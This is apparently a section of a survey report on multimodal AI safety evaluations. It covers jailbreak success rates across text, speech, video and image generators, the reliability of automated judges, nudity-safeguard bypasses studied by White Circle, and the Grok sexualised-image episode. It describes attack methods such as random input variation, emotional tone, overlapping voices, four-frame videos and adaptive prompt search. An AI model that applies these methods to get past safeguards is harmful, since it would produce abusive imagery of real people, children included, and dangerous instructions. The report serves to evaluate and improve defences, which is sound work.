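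GPT-5.2 had a higher safe rate on the three attack sets (97.24%) than on four benchmarks of harmful image-and-text requests without a jailbreak (92.14%). Ma and colleagues conclude from its high scores that it is reasonable to expect strong safety under query-based attacks too, which they didn't test. The OpenRT results from the same month don't support that expectation, since IDEATOR succeeded on 31.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and JOOD on 65.0%.

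In the text evaluation, Qwen3Guard classified 80.76% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so it labeled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that an answer can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. That may have happened often, but the classifier could also have flagged some genuine refusals, for example because they repeated harmful words from the request. People would need to read a sample of these answers to find out.

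If every refusal had counted as safe, GPT-5.2's text score would have been at least 80.76%, and Grok's at least 66.69%, almost as high as its 68.34% with images. The same rule might also raise the image scores, though GPT-5.2's could rise only slightly. Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 refused too rarely for the rule to close the gap between their text and image scores, but the difference in attacks could still explain it.

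An average over attacks is also a poor measure of what a persistent attacker could do. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 text attacks on only 6 of the 100 requests, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 on none. Ma and colleagues scored these results with the judge that came with each attack, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the safe rates. They do suggest that the models' weaknesses vary from request to request, which an attacker with several methods can exploit.

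The comparison leaves out Anthropic's models, as do the JPRO and HACA studies. The only Anthropic model in OpenRT is the small Haiku model. None of the commercial models in these four studies is its vendor's current flagship, so the studies' rankings shouldn't guide a choice between the latest products.

### Image-generation scores

Ma and colleagues also tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which generate images from text. Each model refused about 21% of 315 openly harmful prompts. The safe rates for Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 are 52% and 40% in the report's detailed results, but 60.00% and 47.94% in its summary. The actual rates are therefore uncertain, though Nano Banana Pro leads by about 12 points in both.

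The attack test used two existing jailbreak methods, PGJ and GenBreak, with 100 prompts per topic for each. Grok 4 Fast judged the images. The table gives the results for GenBreak, the more effective method.

| Topic | Nano Banana Pro: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful | Seedream 4.5: refused | Seedream 4.5: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2% | 25% | 58% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | 10% | 25% | 57% | 19% |
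| Hate | 43% | 33% | 11% | 84% |

The report's summary gives safe rates of 54.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream 4.5. Seedream looks much worse here than in the table because the summary counts only harmless images as "safe", so refusing a harmful prompt doesn't raise a generator's safe rate. If refusals also counted as safe, the averages would be 72.33% and 61.67%, and the gap would shrink from 34 points to about 11.

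Seedream produced harmful images less often than Nano Banana Pro for nudity and violence. Its average is worse only because of hate, where 84 of 100 prompts produced harmful images. Which model looks safer therefore depends on whether a customer is more worried about nudity or hateful propaganda. Ma and colleagues say that Nano Banana Pro tends to turn a harmful prompt into a milder picture, while Seedream relies more on refusing, which fits these figures.

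They also wrote prompts based on China's rules for generative AI services. Nano Banana Pro produced safe images for 65.59% of these and refused 6.43%, while Seedream produced safe images for 57.53% and refused 10.00%. Both models did poorly on privacy and intellectual property. Recognising those violations requires knowing what rights a person or owner has, which a filter can't work out by looking for nudity or blood.

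### Answers that sound harmful but do not work

All these comparisons depend on their judges. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, argue that judges often reward an answer for sounding helpful without checking whether its instructions would work. In a sample of 322 multi-step answers from five jailbreak datasets, 94.7% responded to requests for a procedure, so a wrong or missing step might make them useless to an attacker.

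To test the judges, Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers in which models had deliberately given wrong information instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods classified between 57.1% and 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Adding web search to an ordinary model judge lowered its rate only from 57.8% to 57.1%. The researchers didn't check every answer independently, so some that were meant to be wrong may have contained correct information.

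Their own method, SEAV, divides an answer into steps and checks each one against web sources. It then works out which steps depend on others and checks whether their order is possible. Finally, a model scores from 0 to 1 how useful the answer would be for achieving the harmful aim, and any score above 0.25 counts as a success. SEAV reduces the problem but still accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers.

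The researchers also applied SEAV to answers that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Labelled successes checked | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |

The rejected answers are disagreements between SEAV and the original labels, not proven errors, but they show how uncertain a success rate can be. If up to 51% of JPRO's successes on GPT-4o were invalid, its 60.95% success rate would correspond to a rate of usable answers between about 30% and 61%. The true share of invalid successes for JPRO is unknown, and Wu and colleagues tested only text.

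Judge errors can also distort comparisons between vendors. A model that deliberately gives wrong instructions may be less useful to an attacker than one that answers correctly, but a judge that scores only compliance would rate them the same. In JPRO, as in SI-Attack, the same model guided the search and determined the final score, which can inflate the success rate.

On 262 human-labelled answers, SEAV (91.6%) was about as accurate as StrongREJECT (92.0%), which had accepted more deliberately wrong answers than the other existing judges. SEAV can also accept instructions that are correct but too vague to follow. In a separate check of 553 answers from the study's three test sets, only 60.3% of those in scope contained enough detail to be useful.

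Usefulness is also the wrong test for some requests. A model should refuse to explain how to make a weapon of mass destruction, even if its explanation would have been wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using SEAV alongside tests of refusal and harmfulness. A vendor could report both how often its model failed to refuse and how often the resulting answers would have worked.

Checking validity takes much more computation than ordinary judging. SEAV uses about eight model calls and five searches per answer, and checking 1,000 answers one after another costs roughly $200 and takes nine hours. OpenRT's test of ten multimodal models, with 35 attacks and 200 requests each, produces 70,000 final results. Checking them all at that rate would cost about $14,000, not counting the intermediate answers that guide each search. Researchers could reduce the cost by using SEAV only for answers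 that a cheaper judge finds ambiguous or especially dangerous. Wu and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it.

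## Speech and video

Commercial models refuse straightforward harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and several published audio attacks are known text attacks read aloud. Weaknesses specific to audio appear when the tone, the speaker or a background voice matters, because a transcript leaves these out.

Researchers have studied video less. The main experiment on commercial models put written requests in the video frames, so its results apply more to text in images than to video.

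### What a transcript leaves out

Some voice products convert speech to text and pass only the text to the language model, so a text filter can check everything the model receives. Apart from recognition errors, a spoken request is no different to the model from a typed one. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of speech that mixes languages, used this arrangement for the open model Audio Flamingo 3, which otherwise described the recordings instead of answering the questions in them.

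Other models process sound directly, so their input can include pitch, loudness, accent and background noise as well as words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network handles all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs. OpenAI runs a text filter on transcripts of both the user's speech and the model's spoken answers.

That filter receives only part of the model's input. If a user asks a harmless question while a quieter voice gives a harmful instruction, the transcript may contain only the louder voice, while the model may respond to both. The speech recogniser may also mistranscribe a word that the model interprets correctly.

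### GPT-4o's voice in 2024

OpenAI used a synthetic voice to turn its text safety tests into speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time for typed requests and 93% for spoken ones, so the refusals it had learned from text carried over almost completely to speech. Synthetic speech is unusually clean, though, and OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence, without figures, that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards.

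Some risks exist only because the model can speak. In rare cases, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI therefore allows only preset voices and runs an output classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. A text filter can't replace these safeguards, because the words themselves may be harmless.

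Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, tested the model on text, images and sound. The audio test was small because OpenAI hadn't yet opened its audio interface to developers. The researchers took 40 harmful requests, prepared each in five forms, and played synthetic recordings to the phone app. People judged the answers. Averaging the published rates over the four topics gives the following attack success rates:

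| Form of the request | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 0% |
| GCG (computer-optimised text) | 2.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (computer-optimised text) | 5% | 0% |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 87.5% | 80% |
| BAP (rewriting by a language model) | 90% | 85% |

Speaking the requests never raised the success rate, although Ying and colleagues describe audio as a new way to attack the model. PAP and BAP exploited a known text weakness, which remained when the requests were spoken. The slight drop in success rate may reflect GPT-4o's conversational style. It sometimes agreed to help and then asked for details, but the test didn't continue the conversation.

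In the image test, FigStep succeeded 24.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 7.8% on GPT-4V, averaged over ten topics with GPT-4o as the judge. Changing the judge affected the result more than changing the model did. The rate for GPT-4o was 6.6% with Llama Guard and 49.6% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as harmful.

### Success over thousands of variations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly changed versions of a request until one worked. They altered the characters in typed text, the appearance of writing in images, and qualities of recordings such as speed and pitch. They tested 159 HarmBench requests, trying up to 10,000 versions of each in text and up to 7,200 in images or sound. People reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged, and partial help counted as success.

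| Model | Text | Image | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |

The success rate grew with the number of variations N approximately as a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. With invented values of a = 3 and b = 0.3, the rate is 5% after one try, 22% after ten, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. As with SI-Attack, the rate grows more slowly than it would if the tries were independent.

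Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final rates, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the tested range may be less reliable.

After 500 tries, varied recordings had succeeded on about three times as many requests to GPT-4o as unchanged recordings. Luck also mattered. When the researchers sent successful inputs again, they got harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

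The method works on all three kinds of input, so it mainly exposes a general weakness to repeated, varied attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a partial exception, since the attack success rate was about 10 points higher for audio than for text with the same number of tries.

### Tone of voice

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) tested the effect of tone by using a synthetic voice to speak the same 95 harmful requests in different ways. With one try each, the open model Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 requests in a neutral tone, 35 in an angry tone and 38 in a panicked one. This weakness is particular to sound, and a filter that reads only an accurate transcript couldn't distinguish the three versions.

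The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. At least one of six deliveries succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with about 2.1% for a single neutral try. Six independent tries with a 2.1% chance each would succeed at least once for about 12% of requests, so the extra tries could explain most of the increase.

Qian and Li also ran the Best-of-N attack on GPT-4o with about 7,000 variations. It succeeded on 13.2% of the requests, far below the 71% that Hughes and colleagues measured. Qian and Li counted an answer as a success only if it contained a substantial amount of harmful content, but they also used different requests and a different version of GPT-4o's audio interface.

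*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) also tested Qwen2-Audio but found that emotion had the opposite effect. The model failed to refuse 6.92% of requests in a neutral voice, 2.95% in an angry voice and 0.96% of typed requests. This study counted missing refusals, while Qian and Li counted harmful answers. Tone seems to affect the model, but the direction of the effect may depend on the recordings and the scoring method.

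*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared spoken and typed versions of a known attack that wraps a request in a story. On one set of requests, speaking the attack raised its success rate on GPT-4o's voice interface from 44.42% to 57.88%, so much of its success came from a weakness that already existed in text. On the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, the spoken version did slightly worse than the typed one.

### Who is speaking and who is listening

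*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated requests with harmful words from those in which only the sound signals a risk. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests typed in English and 92.1% of clearly spoken ones. GPT-4o Audio refused more than 91% of the spoken requests.

Safeguards for private information carried over to speech less well. When asked to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clear speech. Repeating a user's own account number may do little harm, but the difference shows that not every safeguard carries over to speech.

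The second kind of request would be safe if an adult spoke it in a quiet room. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model recognised the risk and then warned the user or refused. The last column shows the safest result from three text models when the researchers added the missing information in writing.

| Situation | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Risk stated in text |
|---|---|---|---|
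| A child asks about something suitable only for adults | 0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| A speaker with slurred speech asks about a task that requires full alertness | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100% |
| An adult asks while a child is audible nearby | 0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

The voice models did poorly even though a system message reminded them that the speaker and background could matter. The most advanced models could usually identify the voice or sound when asked about it directly, so they often failed to respond to a risk they could recognize. This weakness is specific to audio, but it isn't a jailbreak because nobody requested forbidden content.

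Wang and colleagues also hid harmful instructions behind harmless speech. Of GPT-4o Audio's harmful answers, 66.7% followed instructions that the model handled safely when it heard them alone, compared with 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. These percentages cover only cases in which the model gave a harmful answer, so they are not attack success rates. They suggest that overlapping voices can make a model follow instructions it would refuse from a single voice.

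For newer products, the available comparison comes from a competitor of OpenAI. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the report on a voice model from Alibaba's Qwen family, compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. An automatic judge rated 96% of GPT-Realtime-2's sessions and 92% of the Qwen model's as safe when the models faced repeated questioning and targeted prompting. In a separate comparison by topic, the Qwen model scored higher in nine of ten risk categories. The report has no typed versions of the same sessions, so its results can't show whether speech caused any of the failures.

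### What frame sampling does to a filter

A video consists of many still frames, often with sound. Checking every frame is expensive, so a filter may check only a sample. A one-minute video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, while a filter that checks one per second examines 60. If a harmful scene begins at a random moment and is shorter than the interval between checks, then

chance of checking the scene = length of scene ÷ interval between checks

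A scene lasting half a second therefore has a 50% chance of being checked. If the model and the filter sample different frames, the model may receive the scene even when the filter misses it.

A filter that judges each frame separately can miss a request shown one word at a time, however many frames it checks, because no single frame contains the request. If the filter blocks a video only when a frame's harm score exceeds 5, sixty frames that each score 1 will pass, whatever they mean together. The same problem arises when a harmless image and harmless text combine into a harmful request, but a video can spread the meaning over many more parts. To detect such a request, a filter has to interpret the frames in order, along with any speech.

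### Four-frame videos under 16 policies

Wang, He and colleagues tested four-frame videos in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. Each frame contained the complete harmful request in slightly different words, rather than only part of it. A filter that could read and understand any one frame would have enough information to block the video.

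The requests covered 16 safety policies. The researchers tested three open models with 2,000 requests and, because of the cost, tested GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 160. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers. As controls, they tested older attacks as still images and as videos that repeated the same image four times.

| Input | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, still image | 22.5% | 14.4% |
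| FigStep, repeated image | 28.1% | 15.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench picture with writing, still image | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench picture with writing, repeated image | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| New attack, four different frames | 33.8% | 30.0% |

Turning a harmful image into a video by repeating it doesn't reliably weaken a model's refusals, although the paper claims that this can get past safeguards. On Gemini, repeating the FigStep image added only two successes among 160 requests, and repeating the MM-SafetyBench image reduced successes by ten.

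The new attack beat the repeated FigStep image by 9 requests on GPT-4.1 nano and 23 on Gemini. Chance could explain the first difference but probably not the second. However, the new attack also used a different typed instruction and several wordings of each request, so the gain on Gemini may not come from the video format. Sending the same four frames as separate images with the same instruction would have tested this.

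The new attack's advantage also depends on the judge. On the open model Qwen2-VL, the attack beat the repeated FigStep image by 10.0 percentage points with Llama Guard as the judge, but by only 3.7 with GPT-4o mini. On Qwen2.5-VL, the gap was 7.7 points with Llama Guard and 1.9 with GPT-4o mini.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added the requests to ordinary videos as subtitles. The attack succeeded on up to 38.8% of the requests to Qwen2.5-VL, but on none when the subtitles were invisible, so it depended on the visible text. Most of the evidence suggests that video attacks like this exploit the models' known weakness to writing in images.

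The defence tests provide some evidence of a difference between still images and videos. A system message designed to stop FigStep reduced the success rate of still FigStep images from 24.3% to 8.1%, but it reduced the success rate of the new videos only from 38.8% to 35.6%. A message written for videos lowered the video rate to 26.3%. The researchers didn't measure how often either message made the model refuse harmless videos.

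## Image generators and their nudity safeguards

The attacks described so far used images, sound or video to get harmful text from a model. When a model creates or edits pictures, the picture itself can harm people, including some who have never used the product. Vendors therefore check both the request and the finished image, and an attacker has to get past both checks.

White Circle, an AI security company, reported in autumn 2026 that its automated attack had obtained nude images from OpenAI's and Google's image generators, and that the newest versions failed more often than the older ones. OpenAI's own test found no such increase in failures. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images on a far larger scale, apparently because it lacked some of the safeguards the other products had.

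### Where a generator can stop an image

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several checks. Before the image model starts work, a language model reads the request and refuses it if it violates policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the text and any uploaded picture. It also examines the finished image before the user sees it, and it can block the process at either point.

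The image model can also act as a safeguard if it can't draw something or has been trained not to. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI also trains the image model to avoid forbidden content. *RISE*, the White Circle study by Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), describes such training as normal for commercial generators.

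Misuse of uploaded photographs is harder to detect. A portrait is harmless by itself, and a request to change someone's clothes may be too, so OpenAI analyses the two together to detect malicious edits. But the harm often depends on whether the person in the picture agreed, which this analysis may not reveal.

Punto Informatico's *Nano Banana Pro e ChatGPT Images generano deepfake* reports that in December 2025 Reddit users shared ways to make Google's Nano Banana Pro and ChatGPT Images replace women's clothes with bikinis. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for such an edit, and someone supplied it. Google's spokesperson cited a ban on sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's said that users may not alter a person's appearance without consent. A nudity filter could work as intended and still allow these edits, because a bikini picture usually isn't explicit and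 a photograph doesn't show whether the woman consented to the change.

Classifiers that check the finished image also make mistakes. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes a test of classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on 36,000 synthetic unsafe images in varied contexts. Depending on the classifier, between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images passed as safe.

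If an image gets through every check, OpenAI's remaining safeguard is to label it. The company adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, and metadata about the image's origin. These can help someone prove that the image is artificial.

### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5

ChatGPT Images 2.5 comes with two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI warns that their greater realism could make sexual deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI tested both models and their predecessor, with all safeguards on, using prompts written to provoke violations. An automated grader sorted the results, and the table shows those for sexual content.

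| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 10.4% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Blocked | 87.6% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Violating image shown | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |

The newer models appear safer, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 193 prompts, in which Images 2.0 produced four violating images, Sunburst one and Flare two. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. A test of this size can rule out a collapse of the safeguards, but it could easily miss a doubling of such a low violation rate.

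The three models turned between 82.7% and 89.5% of the hate prompts into harmless images. Ma and colleagues saw Nano Banana Pro respond similarly to harmful prompts. Sexual prompts rarely produced harmless images, so protection against nudity depended mostly on blocking. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the blocks came from checking the request and how many from checking the finished image.

Across all categories, violating images got through for 1.64% of the prompts on Images 2.0, 1.09% on Sunburst and 1.41% on Flare. OpenAI cautions that its figures apply to a fixed set of attacks and that its automated labels may contain errors.

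### How White Circle counted successes

White Circle's system, RISE, searches for prompts that work on a particular product instead of using a fixed set. It writes the prompts with publicly available models and learns from the results. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the generators through the products' developer interfaces, using only text prompts. The study therefore measures whether the generators would create a nude figure, not whether they would undress someone in an uploaded photograph.

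The main comparison covers female nudity, which all the tested vendors prohibit and which people can identify more consistently than the study's other categories. For each product, the researchers made 2,500 image requests while searching for strategies, then 1,500 more with prompts produced using the five best.

They used best-of-three scoring, sending every prompt three times and counting it as a success if at least one image broke the rule. The second stage therefore covered about 500 prompts for each product. The table gives its results as scored by a model and then after people checked the images.

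| Product | Flagged by the model | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The highest rate, 13%, belongs to DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, and is the share of prompts that produced at least one violating image in three attempts. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) wrongly attributes it to ChatGPT and describes it as a share of attempts. The rate for GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter as high. The share of its images that were violating was between 1.1%, if each successful prompt produced one, and 3.3%, if each produced three.

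Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the images by scoring each one from 0 to 1 against a written definition of a violation. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a success. To calibrate this judge, members of the research team sorted about 1,300 images into three categories: harmless or weak, borderline, and explicit. Only explicit images counted as violations.

One calibration set contained 64 images from GPT-Image-2, of which people labelled 21 explicit. The published rates imply the following counts for Gemini and for two judges that earlier studies had used, the vision-language model InternVL2 and the nudity detector NudeNet:

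| Judge | Images flagged | Explicit images found | Explicit images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| InternVL2 | About 60 | 20 | 1 |
| NudeNet | 7 | 5 | 16 |

InternVL2 flagged nearly everything, while NudeNet missed most of the violations. Gemini did better, but about a third of the images it flagged weren't explicit, so the researchers based their main nudity results on human review. People reviewed only the images Gemini had flagged, and Gemini missed 6 of the 21 explicit images, so the confirmed rates may be somewhat too low.

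Weak judges can make an attack look much more successful than it is. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an earlier attack, RPG-RT, on DALL·E 3, NudeNet counted success on 17 of 33 prompts, but the calibrated Gemini judge accepted only 3 of the 990 images. Three other methods succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts against open generators but never on DALL·E 3. These reruns may have underestimated the older attacks, which had to be reconstructed because some of the original prompts and training data weren't public.

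The human labels also have limits. The labellers belonged to the team whose attack they were judging and had no detailed instructions. Their agreement on nudity was moderate, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Nudity was the best-protected category on GPT-Image-2. For most results in the other categories, the researchers checked only a sample of the flagged images and multiplied the judge's success rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed. On hate, for example, the judge, Gemini, marked 51.7% of prompts to GPT-Image-2 as successful, and people confirmed 60% of its flags, so the adjusted success rate was about 31%.

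| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

OpenAI's rate for nudity fell by three quarters between DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, while its rates for self-injury and graphic violence rose. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for self-injury and graphic violence. Images with more realistic wounds may also meet the judge's criteria more often, even if the generator's safeguards are no weaker.

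### Why newer models might score worse

After White Circle finished these tests, OpenAI and Google released new image models, which the company also tested. EURweb, a US news site relying on another outlet's report, gives attack success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. The September preprint covers only the older models.

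The older figures in that comparison are the ones people had confirmed, but EURweb doesn't say whether people also confirmed the new ones. If the new figures came from Gemini alone, they should be compared with Gemini's figures for the older models. The rise would then be much smaller, from 15.8% to 20.7% for Google and from 5.1% to 7.8% for OpenAI.

Luck in the search also affects the result. On White Circle's own test system, three searches with the same settings averaged 4.75%, but another with the same budget reached only 3.67%. A doubling is larger than that gap, so the rise is probably not just luck if the new figures are comparable. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that strategies found on one product can serve as the starting point for a search on another. If the tests of the newer models began that way, their higher rates could also partly reflect a better-prepared attack.

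Even a real increase could have several causes, because a violating image has to pass every stage:

success per attempt = share of prompts passing the request check × share of those for which the model draws a violation × share of violations the image check misses

Suppose 20% of the attack prompts pass the first check, the model produces a prohibited image for 30% of those, and the final check, on the finished image, misses half of the prohibited images. The success rate is 3%. If a new model follows complicated instructions better and produces a prohibited image for 70% of the prompts that pass, the rate rises to 7%, although both checks work as before. A weaker final check could also raise the rate.

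White Circle has suggested two explanations, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have prioritized capabilities over safeguards. Watson notes that White Circle has no proof of either. The first explanation concerns the middle term of the formula, while the second could affect any of its three terms.

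The study's own test system shows how much the checks alone can matter. It combined an open image generator with OpenAI's moderation service, and the researchers could adjust how readily the service blocked sexual content. With the same generator, an older attack improved with the calibrated judge succeeded on 13.0% of images under the permissive setting and on none under the strict one. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run this test on a commercial product, because it requires changing one stage while holding the others fixed.

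OpenAI's own figures show the opposite, with fewer sexual images getting past the safeguards on Flare than on Images 2.0. Both results can be correct. A vendor can strengthen its safeguards against known prompts while a system that adapts to the new model finds others. White Circle also allowed three images per prompt and used the developer interface, whose safeguards may differ from those in ChatGPT. OpenAI's test produced only a handful of violating images, too few to contradict White Circle's result.

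OpenAI and Google had not answered questions from Ars Technica, a technology news site, when Watson published its article. Infobae reports that White Circle shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, but doesn't name them. The company plans to present the study in November at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and to release its code so that vendors can repeat the tests. It will withhold the successful prompts and strategies.

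White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent tests, because the laboratories now assess their own safety and publish their own results. His company works in AI security and could benefit from such a rule. But the conflicting results for Flare illustrate his point, since neither side has published enough for an outsider to explain the difference.

### Grok and the missing safeguard

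RISE made 4,000 image requests to GPT-Image-2 over its two stages, which produced about 30 prompts that got past OpenAI's safeguards. Grok's users in January 2026 don't seem to have needed similar persistence.

*OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them included children. "Sexualised" covers more than the explicit nudity White Circle counted. The estimate also can't be converted into an attack success rate because it doesn't include the number of requests Grok refused.

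On 14 January, X, the social network that offers Grok, restricted the chatbot's image editing but kept it available to paying users. Charging for access reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't stop a paying user from making a harmful image.

A tester can distinguish a missing safeguard from a bypassed one by sending an undisguised request. The safeguard is missing if the product fulfils that request, and bypassed if the product refuses it but fulfils a disguised version. Punto Informatico describes Grok as the exception among the major chatbots because it allowed sexually explicit images. A product that allows them can't rely on a general nudity filter. It needs narrower rules that protect children and real people who haven't consented, and those are harder to enforce.

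Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July the security company Mindgard got around Grok's image safeguards with a jailbreak it had first used on ChatGPT. The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content.

Missing and bypassed safeguards need different repairs. A vendor can add a missing rule quickly, as X's restriction suggests, but a patch against one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. A bypass can also become widespread if someone publishes it. The Reddit forum where users shared bypass methods for Google's and OpenAI's tools had more than 200,000 followers before Reddit closed it.

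Blocking abusive images before they are generated matters more because the abuse is hard to find afterwards. Infobae describes a study of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom that Google published in July. Much of the non-consensual sexual content made with AI circulates in direct messages or stays in private cloud storage. Of the people who admitted making AI nudes, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. The study concludes that mandatory safeguards could deter some of this abuse. People acting on a whim may well give up after a refusal, even if a determined attacker would not.

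The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that looks for child abuse material online, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that qualified as such material under British law. According to Watson, that was about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The figure doesn't show which generators people used, and some of the images may have come from open models with no external filters. The organisation wants developers to build safeguards into their generators and test them before release.

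Amended EU rules prohibit AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

### What stricter filters block

A vendor can reduce violations by blocking more images, but it will also block some legitimate ones. In White Circle's sample of 64 images from GPT-Image-2, InternVL2 flagged 20 of the 21 explicit images and about 40 that people hadn't labelled explicit, so as a filter it would have blocked almost all of them. The sample contained many borderline images, so the error rate would be lower in ordinary use.

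When forbidden images are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block many legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests would produce a forbidden image. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the others stops 95 forbidden images and 495 legitimate ones.

Users on Google's developer forum complain that nudity safeguards block harmless images. In the thread *Nano Banana Pro*, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear trade writes that the generator had begun to reject ordinary product images, including swimwear and everyday clothing. A swimwear designer reports that a filter had flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another user couldn't make a video of a fictional woman taking a selfie in a dress. Several say they had used the tool to replace expensive photo shoots and now have to go back to them.

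The first user asks Google to restore the settings in place before 20 January. That date is six days after X restricted Grok's image editing. The user also mentions the public debate about abusive images, but the thread contains no evidence that the Grok case caused Google's change.

In *Nano Banana Pro suddenly blocking non-NSFW ecommerce underwear images with IMAGE_SAFETY error*, a seller reports that previously working prompts had begun to fail at the last stage, even with the adjustable settings for sexual content at their most permissive level. This suggests that the check on the finished image had become stricter and that customers couldn't turn it off.

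These complaints come from people with a reason to write, so they can't establish what share of legitimate images Google blocks. OpenAI's card doesn't give that figure for its own product either, because all its test prompts were attempts to provoke a violation. A vendor could measure how often it blocks legitimate requests by testing ordinary prompts for swimwear, medical illustrations and classical art alongside the attacks, then publishing the error rate for each group.

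Some users on the forum want Google to verify their age and then allow adult content. Age checks would help keep such content from children, and they might let a lingerie seller work with fewer refusals. They wouldn't protect the woman in the sari, because checking the user's age doesn't show whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit.

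## How vendors respond to reported weaknesses

Researchers who get past a vendor's safeguards usually tell the vendor privately before they publish. The vendor then has to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is, fix it and test the fix. Software companies have handled ordinary security flaws this way for decades, but the process works poorly for jailbreaks because an input may work on one try and fail on the next, and a patch that blocks one wording can leave many similar ones working.

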